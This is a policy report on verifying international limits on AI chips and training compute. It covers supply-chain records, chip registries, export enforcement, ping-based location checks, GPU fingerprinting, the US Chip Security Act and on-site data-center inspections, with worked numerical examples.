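# Technical skills and infrastructure needed to verify limits on AI compute and training

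## What has to be checked, and what skills the checks could call for

Verifying limits on AI compute means checking whether a company or a state keeps to an agreement about how many AI chips it holds or what it does with them. AI chips are processors built for the calculations of large AI models, such as Nvidia's data-center graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Compute means both computing capacity and the amount of calculation done with it. That amount is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

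Developers use AI chips for training and inference. Training makes a model more capable by changing its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months. Inference runs a finished model to produce answers. Most training and inference happen in data centers, buildings that supply racks of chips with power, cooling and fast connections. The largest models are far too big for one chip, so the chips working on a model need these connections to exchange data constantly.

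### Why agreements would target chips

An agreement could in principle limit any of the data, algorithms and chips that AI depends on, but data and algorithms are very easy to copy and small enough to carry in a pocket. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, makes the technical case for limiting compute instead. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, requires compute. Compute takes up visible space, sellers can withhold it, and inspectors can measure it. Production is also concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

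In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) prefer counting compute to metering electricity because electricity, though it might look easier to meter, has so many other uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say it makes more sense to track chips from the factory than to search for secret data centers. The chip supply chain is narrow, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a verifier who watches only the largest data centers could miss such a run.

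Harack, Trager and colleagues concede in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the most powerful gaming GPUs are nearly as capable as AI chips. Any definition of "AI chip" therefore leaves out some useful hardware. Limits also become less effective as chips get faster and algorithms get more out of each FLOP. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed compute limit could hold back a given capability indefinitely. In their view, verification delays advances at the frontier, which gives others time to prepare defenses.

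### Three example rules

Baker and colleagues list many rules an agreement might contain, from compulsory safety tests to limits on military models. Three simpler rules cover most of what this report discusses.

One type of limit is an agreed cap on the number of chips each party may control. The verifier, meaning the state or international body that does the checking, needs to know how many chips exist and who has them, but not what the chips calculate.

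Another limit is a cap on the FLOP used in a training run, for example 10^26. A chip count helps by showing the maximum computation possible, but the verifier must also find out what the chips were used for and whether one large run was reported as two smaller ones. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on the lessons of arms control, examines a weaker version of this rule, in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any run above a threshold and let the other side monitor it. Development would continue, but each country would have warning of the other's large runs.

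The last limit is a halt to training while inference continues. It is easy to state but probably the hardest of the three to check. If every chip had to be off, a warm server would be evidence of cheating, but under this rule servers can be warm from permitted inference. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of Scher and Thiergart's report, points out that most chips that run AI can also train it. The verifier therefore has to tell training from inference, preferably without seeing the model. The two also overlap, because reinforcement learning, a large part of modern training, consists largely of running the model and scoring its answers.

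### Four questions for the verifier

Baker and colleagues break the problem into four questions. They start with a declaration, in which the operator (the company or state whose chips are under scrutiny) reports which large groups of chips it owns and what it has done with them. Anything it does not report is undeclared.

Are the declared uses described truthfully? An operator might report three months of inference when the chips spent one of those months on training.

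Verifiers have to check whether the declared uses obey the rule, because an honest declaration can still describe a violation. Baker and colleagues imagine an operator that openly reports a deployment and hopes nobody notices the missing approval, or one that hands over its real training data, which contains forbidden biological sequences.

Verifiers have to check whether all use of the known sites is accounted for, because an operator could report some of the work truthfully and leave out the rest.

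Verifiers have to check whether hidden sites exist. They need to look for secret buildings, undeclared machines inside a known data center, and large collections of chips scattered over many small locations.

If all the answers are satisfactory, no large violation can remain, because every large use of compute is either declared or undeclared and the questions cover both. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Baker and colleagues leave out smaller activity, partly because checking it would mean intruding on ordinary computers.

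The example rules don't all depend equally on these four questions. Checking a cap on chips held mostly requires a correct count and confirmation that no chips are hidden. For a FLOP cap, the verifier needs all four answers. Under a training halt, the second question is nearly trivial, since any declared training is a violation. The harder task is checking that the declared inference really was inference and that it accounts for all of the site's working hours.

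An operator who wants to cheat will do it where the risk of discovery is lowest, so a verification regime is only about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose a verifier would have a 90% chance of catching a false declaration, a rule-breaking use or unreported work at a known site, but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden site. A sensible cheat would use a hidden site, so the chance of catching them would be about 20%, and adding a hundred inspectors at the known sites would not raise it. Baker and colleagues note an exception, in which an operator combines several violations that are each too small to count as large. They suggest a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each part of the check at half the real limit.

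Baker and colleagues also describe six sources of evidence, each of which could in principle be used for all four questions: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The human sources need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against loyal, well-rehearsed staff. The technical sources could give stronger assurance, but Baker and colleagues expect a determined operator to get around them until much more has been researched and built.

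### How much of this is possible

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues, a large group convened around the University of Oxford, assessed how far states could verify several kinds of AI agreement, either immediately or after five years of serious effort.

| Example agreement | If implemented at once | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
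| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A FLOP cap and a training halt both belong in the row on data-center computations. A cap on the number of chips held only partly belongs there, because it does not depend on what the chips compute. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors with access to data centers could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most of the other methods they review need years of research first.

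Harack and colleagues reached the "yes" in that row on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to split training over many sites with little loss and that states will want to keep much of the work secret. They propose building monitoring devices for data centers, and a neutral data center that both sides have inspected and where neither can see the other's secrets. Some of the devices might take only months of focused work, but new security features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's stock. The "yes" is less certain than it looks, because all of this is expert judgment about equipment that mostly does not exist yet. The five years count from the start of the effort. Other experts disagree widely about hardware-based checks between rival states, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board heard estimates ranging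 from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

Verification became a political issue in 2026. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that companies and countries can only slow down together if each can verify that the others are doing it. In November Anthropic's chief executive outlined legislation on frontier AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause but wants outside evaluators inside the companies and speed limits on AI that improves AI. The proposed legal wait before a new model may help build its successor is 60 to 90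 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. On November 30 the British Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), announced that Burnham is seeking urgent international agreement on four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risk. Both Amodei's outline and Burnham's guardrails would need people who can do the checking, although neither would cap chips or halt training. Counting chips would do little to show whether a company had respected a 60-day wait.

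### Who could do the work

The people who might carry out a check fall into four groups. A general inspector is a customs officer, auditor or inspector who can do the task with a written procedure and some weeks of training. A technical professional is a qualified worker from a large labor market, such as an electrical engineer, a network engineer or a forensic accountant. A rare specialist comes from a small pool, such as people who find security holes in chips for a living or who have helped to run a very large training run. An intelligence service is a state body with secret sources, satellites or intercepts. It is set apart by these resources more than by greater skill, and a verifier cannot hire one on the market.

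Different stages of a check can need different people, so the question of which group a check needs usually has no clear answer. The stages are designing the method, vetting the equipment, carrying out the procedure, and interpreting any odd results.

In a ping-based location check, a server sends a chip a message and times the signed reply to work out how far away the chip can be. Designing the check takes knowledge of cryptography and networks, while running it takes a computer and an operator who can follow instructions. Vetting it is harder and depends on a handful of experts. The chip signs its replies with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart identify theft of that key as the main security problem, since anyone who extracts it can pose as the chip from anywhere. Only a rare specialist can judge how hard the extraction would be. When a reply comes back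 late, someone also has to decide whether the chip has moved or the network was busy.

Vetting is harder because neither side trusts the other. The verifier worries that the operator has rigged the equipment, and the operator worries that the equipment is meant for spying. Neither can check just by opening an advanced chip. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the whole structure of a finished chip, except perhaps by techniques that destroy it.

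Judging an odd result is only partly a technical matter. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would have to settle some of the doubtful cases. But both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, not a seismologist's calculation, and the treaty that followed did not cover underground tests. With AI, engineers could likewise explain what might have caused a strange reading, but governments would have to decide whether it justified shutting down a rival's data center. The options that Baker and colleagues list for an ambiguous finding start with a request for clarification and go on through a focused investigation and more intrusive checks to a temporary shutdown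 of the chips or partial penalties.

A check is routine when the inspector examines a physical object, follows a written procedure and gets a clear pass or fail, and when even a skilled deceiver has few ways to fake the result. Comparing a chip's serial number with a list comes close to this, at least while labels are hard to forge. Checking a job's power use is less routine. Any electrician can read the meter, but someone has to work out what the declared job should have drawn before a reading of 90 megawatts can count as a pass or a fail, and an operator who knows the method can adjust the job to draw the expected amount. Scher and Thiergart expect classifying a chip's activity from its power use to be difficult against a well-resourced state.

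Room for deception probably matters most of the four, because it can undo the others. For example, a cheat can study the same written procedure that a customs officer can follow.

### An example site

An imaginary site illustrates the scale. Its operator has declared 100,000 AI chips, each of which can do about 10^15 FLOP per second and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. These figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. The speed is close to the rating of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and newer chips are faster. The size is realistic for a leading developer, because Baker and colleagues put frontier development near hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

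The site draws 100,000 × 1.4 kilowatts, or 140 megawatts, about the average draw of 115,000 American homes. Its rated speed is 10^20 FLOP per second. Real training runs fall well short of that because chips spend time waiting for data. If they reach 40% of the rated speed, or 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, the whole site would use up a cap of 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

An operator willing to train for a full year could break the cap with far fewer chips. It would need about 7,900, roughly 8% of the site, drawing 11 megawatts. A verifier could therefore count all 100,000 chips correctly, account for 90% of their working time, and still miss enough compute for a forbidden training run. The 7,900 chips could also be housed in a few undeclared buildings.

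## Counting chips through factories, customs and ownership records

If an operator puts 7,900 chips in undeclared buildings, a verifier won't find them by counting chips in the declared data center. The verifier could still notice that they are missing, because a factory made them and somebody bought them. Most AI chips cross a border and change owners before anyone switches them on, and each step leaves business records. Comparing those records is mostly work for auditors, but it takes an engineer to judge one important number at the factory.

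A chip factory prints many copies of a chip on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimeters across, and tests which copies work. A packaging plant cuts up the wafer and joins each working chip to stacks of fast memory. The finished part gets a serial number and goes into a server, often with seven others. The server then goes to a buyer.

| Step | Record | Who can check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
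| Factory output | Wafers processed, test results for each wafer | Auditor for the wafers, semiconductor engineer for the test results | Working chips reported as defective |
| Packaging | Chips and memory stacks received, finished parts shipped | Auditor | False claims of breakage, work at an undeclared plant |
| Serial number | Printed label, plus an identity stored inside the chip | General inspector with a scanner | Swapped labels, parts that never got a number |
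| Export papers | License, invoice, buyer's statement of use | Customs officer or auditor | Front companies, false statements |
| Customs entry | Type of goods, value, weight, importer | Customs officer | Mislabeled goods, later shipment to a third country |
| Resale | Invoices, company ownership records | Forensic accountant | Private sales, hidden owners |
| Scrapping | Recycler's certificate | General inspector who watches the destruction | Chips that a recycler sold instead of shredding |

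### How a factory could hide 30,000 chips

Take a factory that finishes 10,000 wafers with 60 large chips on each, which is about what fits when one chip covers 8 square centimeters. The factory declares a yield of 80%, meaning that 80% of the chips work, but the true yield is 85%. All these numbers are assumptions, as is the simplification that each finished part contains one chip. (Nvidia's B200 contains two.)

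The wafers hold 600,000 chips, of which 510,000 work. The factory reports only 480,000 working chips, so 30,000 go unrecorded. At the speed assumed for the example site, those 30,000 could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 96 days.

An auditor would find nothing wrong. The invoices for blank wafers match the 10,000 finished ones, the sales ledger matches the 480,000 chips, and 120,000 declared rejects account for the rest. Matching invoices works because the other company in each sale has its own copy and its own reasons to keep accurate records. The yield isn't part of any sale, so there is no second record to check it against.

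Judging whether an 80% yield is believable takes an engineer who knows such production lines. In the simplest textbook model, yield equals e^(−AD), where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter. For a chip of 8 square centimeters, a yield of 80% means D is about 0.028, and 85% means about 0.020. The engineer has to judge which defect rate is right for this process in this factory, and how mature the production line is, since defect rates fall as it matures. Makers also sell partly defective chips with the bad sections switched off, so the number of "working" chips depends on where the maker sets the pass mark. Even a good engineer with all the test logs might not be able to estimate the yield to within five percentage points.

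The verifier could reduce part of this problem to stock-taking by requiring the factory to keep its rejects. If the true yield is 85%, there are only 90,000 rejects, so a factory that declares 120,000 has to get another 30,000 dead chips elsewhere. A general inspector can count the rejects, but an engineer would still have to retest a sample in case the pile contains working chips or scrap from another product.

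An auditor can also check chip counts against the sales records of the companies that make the memory. Each Nvidia H200 uses six memory stacks, so hiding 30,000 H200s would mean hiding 180,000 stacks. The B200 uses eight stacks of the same type, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s if memory is scarce (IFP, 2026). These records help much less if one state controls both the chip factory and the memory factory.

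Outsiders can also estimate the number of chips from financial data. The research group Epoch AI estimates chip sales from earnings reports and press reports of prices, and for Google's chips it adds a model of production costs. For Huawei it relies on other analysts' estimates. This method might expose a factory that hid half its output, but it is too coarse to detect 30,000 hidden chips. At $30,000 each, those chips would be worth about $900 million, while Nvidia alone sells tens of billions of dollars' worth in a quarter.

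### Reconciling a registry

A chip registry is a central list of AI chips with the serial number, owner and location of each. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends pairing such a list with remote location checks. Keeping the registry accurate is much like auditing stock in a warehouse.

Suppose the operator of the example site reports that it started the year with 80,000 chips, bought 25,000, sold 3,000 and scrapped 2,000. It should now have 80,000 + 25,000 − 3,000 − 2,000 = 100,000, which is what it declared. The auditor then checks the sellers' books and finds that they delivered 26,500 chips to this operator, 1,500 more than it reported buying. The auditor matches serial numbers to list the 1,500 chips, and the operator has to explain each one.

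Many discrepancies will have ordinary explanations, such as a shipment that left in December and arrived in January, or a faulty batch returned under warranty. If the shipping company's papers account for 1,100 of 1,500 missing chips, an inspector looks for the other 400.

Inspectors also have to check in the other direction, by picking a chip in a server and looking up its number in the registry. A chip with no entry is more serious than a late delivery, because it may mean that someone is making chips without recording them. This check is also the only way to find the 30,000 chips from the factory example with a registry. Neither the factory nor any buyer has entered them, so the records match without them.

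Chips can easily be recorded as scrapped without being destroyed. The 2,000 chips listed as scrapped might have a recycler's certificate and still be for sale at a second-hand dealer. An inspector can prevent this by reading each serial number and watching the chips being shredded, which takes very little training.

The millions of AI chips already in use are harder to count than new ones, because a new registry would depend on their owners to declare them. Old sales records would help trace chips that large buyers bought directly from the maker, but would help much less with chips that brokers have resold several times.

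### What export enforcement has caught

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of these records. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

A customs officer first has to recognize a restricted chip. Whether a chip is restricted depends on its total performance, its performance for its size, and whether the maker designed or marketed it for data centers. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, has worked through more than 900 products to decide which ones the rules cover. Officers can't repeat that analysis at a port, but they can check a part number against a list drawn up by experts. But IFP notes that BIS has allowed sales of the H200 to China case by case since January 2026, so an officer who finds one on its way there also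 has to establish whether a license covers that particular chip.

After delivery, BIS can do an end-use check, which means sending someone to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. Much of this is ordinary inspection work, but there are too few people to do it often. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, calls on-site inspections effective but so labor-intensive that they suit only high-risk sales. BIS also has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it for 2027, but Avellar expects that even this would leave a gap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a crackdown on smuggling as almost impossible with BIS's current resources.

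In 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. It considered tens or hundreds tolerable. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) drew on reporting from six news outlets that put the 2024 total at tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands. Better records would narrow this very wide range.

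Some individual cases are big enough to matter for a training limit. CNAS lists an order for servers containing 2,400 Nvidia H100s at $120 million, or $50,000 per chip, and describes a case in which Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. At the same price per chip, those servers would hold 7,800 chips, almost exactly the number the imaginary operator needs for its year-long secret run. Later cases are larger. Epoch AI's study of smuggling cites the Financial Times's figure of more than $1 billion in chips between April and July 2025, and the US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

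Public records reveal only a little of this. In September, C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, published findings from Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings. Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The analysts also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The purchases and shipments total about $15 million, less than 1% of the sum in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the true volume because it counted only chips that the documents name explicitly.

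The same investigation covers Megaspeed, a company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS found a web of owners who may have ties to China. Even if every customs form were accurate, the verifier of a cap on chips would still not know which country's total should include them. Finding out requires a forensic accountant who can trace shareholders through several countries, and sometimes an intelligence service.

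Avellar suggests having exporters search corporate filings for hidden owners before they sell. This can stop a bad sale, but it won't show what the buyer does later. Video inspections are a cheaper way to follow up, although the operator could stage the scene or generate the video with AI. Accredited private auditors could take on some of the visits, but there is no system yet for accrediting them.

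US authorities have also hidden trackers in some server shipments they considered high-risk, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), which cites Reuters. This method works only for shipments that someone already suspects.

### Timing a chip's reply

A ping-based location check could tell inspectors which chips to look for. It works as follows:

1. Before the sale, the manufacturer stores a private key in the chip and gives the verifier a matching public key. The public key can confirm the chip's signature but cannot produce it.
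2. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, an old recorded reply is useless.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.
5. The server multiplies half the round-trip time by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

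If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction. Light covers about 200,000 kilometers per second in optical fiber, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the landmark server. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometers per second, which gives 1,500 kilometers, because a determined state could build a radio link that comes close to that speed. Measurements from several landmark servers each give a circle, and the chip must be in the area where the circles overlap.

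Congestion, detours in the cable and slow processing all lengthen the reply, so they can only make a chip look farther away than it is. The verifier can therefore ping a chip many times and keep the fastest reply. For example, the Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometers from a landmark in Singapore, so a reply from there needs at least 13 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip that replies to the Singapore landmark in 6 milliseconds is not in Hainan or mainland China.

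This holds only while the key stays secret inside the right chip and the software measures time correctly. Ordinary internet pings lack this protection. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes attacks that lengthen some delays and shorten others. Used together, they can fake a position to within a few tens of kilometers of a chosen point.

Even without tampering, location measurements are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to detect that an operator has moved 7,900 chips to an undeclared warehouse across town. The method is therefore much better suited to export controls than to finding hidden sites.

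A diverted chip also may not respond to the check. The verifier would then have a list of unresponsive chips, most of them probably not diverted. If 2% of 100,000 chips were unresponsive because they were broken, in storage or kept as spares, the verifier would have 2,000 chips to investigate. Avellar notes that timing checks offer little visibility into uninstalled chips during shipping or in warehouses.

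### Costs and objections

The IAPS paper estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, gives a less optimistic assessment, calling the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The two assessments may be compatible, because a million dollars could pay for software and some servers but not for many visits to data centers in Southeast Asia.

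CSET compared location methods by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It preferred a central system of pings to video inspections, inventory software and having owners mail chips in. Physical inspections would follow up leads from the pings, which cost less than inspections and scale better. CSET expects such a system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have had too little attention.

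CSET also recommends that one body keep what is essentially a registry of where every chip is supposed to be, however many times the chip changes hands. An independent company certified by BIS would run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act, a proposed US law, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, had apparently told Representative Bill Foster in private that it could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report. Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

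Nvidia then did much of this by itself. On November 30 it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia will also send inspectors to sites, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

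Location tracking therefore seems feasible, at least for cooperative customers. It is still unclear whether it works against uncooperative ones. Nvidia's plan also has the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid, because the company would be checking up on its own customers.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location does not show who is using it or for what. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company, or it might be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Better engineering would not close this gap, which is serious for a limit on training.

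Some critics also worry about spyware and privacy. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports tracking, replies that the software would reveal a chip's approximate region and nothing about its models, data or calculations, and that chip companies already collect more revealing information about their customers. That is a fair answer for the scheme as proposed, but a rival government would still want its own specialists to confirm that the software does only what supporters say.

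### Recognizing a chip by its physical fingerprint

Someone who stole a chip's key could use a cheap decoy to answer the pings while the real chip was somewhere else. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying the chip by tiny manufacturing differences, which are harder to copy than a key.

Their test makes many of a GPU's processing units race to read and increase the same counter. The order in which they reach it varies slightly from one chip to the next, which gives each chip a fingerprint. The verifier sends a seed, a number that determines which parts of the chip take part and how long each one waits, so a different seed produces a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many secret seeds before selling it. Later the verifier would send one of those seeds, compare the result with the record and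 time the reply.

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s from a cloud service and ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They used eight runs of every ten as the record and tried to identify the chips from the other two. Using a single run, they were right 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match of two runs, they identified every chip correctly.

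That is impressive for a method that needs only software. But 24 chips is a small sample, and a perfect score is still compatible with an error rate of up to 1.5%. At the example site, which has 100,000 chips, that rate would mean as many as 1,500 misidentified chips in each round. Telling that many chips apart is also harder than telling 24 apart. Tee and Happel have not established whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use.

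Timing may be the bigger problem. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than a 10-millisecond ping. An operator who found a way to run the test just 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometers, measured along the fiber. Tee and Happel acknowledge this risk and say that ruling it out would require experts, preferably with inside knowledge of the chip, to try repeatedly to break the method.

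Registration would also take factory time. Monthly checks for five years need 60 seeds, since each seed can safely be used only once. With eight recorded runs per seed, testing would take about 23 minutes per chip.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tries to link a particular GPU to a place on the network without the manufacturer's help, using measurements that an ordinary cloud customer can run. It notes that Nvidia's own system for confirming a GPU's identity does not establish where the machine is.

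### Which tasks need which people

The assignments below are estimates. They use the four groups and four stages from the previous section.

| Task | Design the method | Vet the equipment | Carry it out | Judge an anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match invoices, wafers and serial numbers | Technical professional | Technical professional | General inspector | Technical professional |
| Judge a factory's yield | Technical professional | Technical professional | Technical professional | Rare specialist, for the newest processes |
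| Check goods at customs | Technical professional | Technical professional | General inspector | Technical professional |
| Trace hidden owners | Technical professional | Not needed | Technical professional | Technical professional or intelligence service |
| Visit a buyer | General inspector | Not needed | General inspector | Technical professional |
| Time a chip's reply | Technical professional | Rare specialist | General inspector | Technical professional |
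| Match a chip's fingerprint | Rare specialist | Rare specialist | General inspector | Rare specialist |

General inspectors can carry out five of the seven tasks, yet BIS is still overwhelmed, so for most of this work a shortage of inspectors is a bigger obstacle than a lack of skill. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues for location checks as a way to direct a small staff to the most suspicious chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of whether technical controls could replace enforcement by institutions. They probably could not, since every late or missing reply creates work for an inspector.

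### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require companies to have a way to show that the advanced AI chips they export have not gone to a forbidden destination. As of December 8, 2026, it was close to becoming law. That day, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote within the week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*.

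The act took more than a year to get this far. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and Huizenga (2026) drafted an amendment in June to add chip security provisions to the House defense bill. In July the act was set to go into the Senate's defense bill as well, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the act needed. Politico called this a significant endorsement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's chances of becoming law look good.

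The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists ping-based checks as only one of several acceptable methods. Others include periodic audits at the buyer's site and certificates from an American company that controls the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds a similar list in the committee's March 2026 version, which leaves the choice to the Commerce Department. A company might therefore be able to comply with nothing more technical than a periodic stock count.

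Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects to the word "periodic". If an owner knows when the auditors are coming, it can move chips before they arrive, so at least some visits should come at random times or at very short notice. The text seems to permit surprise visits but does not require them.

The deadlines are also long. The March version gives the Commerce Department a year to require basic tracking, up from 180 days in the original bill. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, because the department has two years to study them and up to two more to require them.

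The March version also allows the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but does not require it to. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. Without the record, the treaty's verifier would have to rely on owners' declarations even for chips exported after the act took effect.

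## Inspecting a declared data center on site

A registry and timing checks can give the verifier a list of the chips that should be in a building, but someone still has to go there to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, rates physical inspection as deployable now, though too labor-intensive to be continuous. It also cites a framework by Brundage and colleagues whose top level combines short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample hardware and monitoring for active deception. They consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

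The $2.5 billion Supermicro case shows why on-site inspectors need to guard against deception. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the defendants used thousands of non-working dummy servers to stand in for real ones that had already gone to China. They placed some in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's own audit in August 2025, and again for a visit by the US Commerce Department. Before that visit, surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies. These are allegations, and the company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). But an inspector who only counted servers and read labels could easily have missed the substitution.

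### The visit in outline

If the example site's 100,000 chips are installed with eight in each server and four servers in each rack, the site has 12,500 servers in 3,125 racks. The times below are rough estimates for a site of this size.

| Step | Equipment | Time | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the floor plan and chip list | Building drawings, wiring diagrams | One or two weeks before the visit | Rooms with no stated use, far more transformers than the chips need |
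| Walk the building | Laser scanner, infrared camera | Two days | Pipes or cables that disappear into a wall |
| Count racks | Tablet with the floor plan | 9 hours for one person | Dark or half-empty racks |
| Read random serial numbers | Barcode scanner | 15 hours for one person, for 299 servers | Wrong numbers, fresh or crooked labels |
| Open a smaller sample | Hand tools, test computer | 44 hours for a pair, for 59 servers | Empty slots, older chips, scratched screws |
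| Compare electricity use | Meters on every supply | A few days to install, then a week or more of readings | A gap that the workload does not explain |
| Check cabling | Network map, fiber tester | 30 hours for one engineer, for the same 59 servers | Links missing from the map |
| Place seals and cameras | Numbered seals, several hundred cameras | Several weeks | Broken seals, gaps in the video |
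| Return unannounced | Scanner and hand tools | One or two days | Delay at the gate, many servers away for "repair" |

Leaving aside the meters, seals and cameras, a team of ten could finish the first visit in about a week.

### The floor plan and the walk

The operator supplies the floor plan, so the inspectors start by checking it for signs that it is wrong. An electrical engineer adds up the capacity of the transformers, the generators and the cooling plant, and compares each total with the 140 megawatts that the declared chips should draw. Spare capacity is normal, because operators install backups and leave room to grow, but the operator should be able to explain each surplus unit.

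General inspectors walk every corridor with the drawings and open every door. They can also find space missing from the drawings with little effort, by measuring the outside of the building and subtracting the rooms shown.

At this density, the 7,900 chips for the secret training run would fill 247 racks. Allowing three square meters per rack, including the aisles, a hidden hall would need about 740 square meters, nearly three tennis courts. Newer racks that hold 72 chips each would cut the floor space by more than half, but the hall would still need 11 megawatts of power and a way to remove the heat.

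### Verifying the building while it goes up

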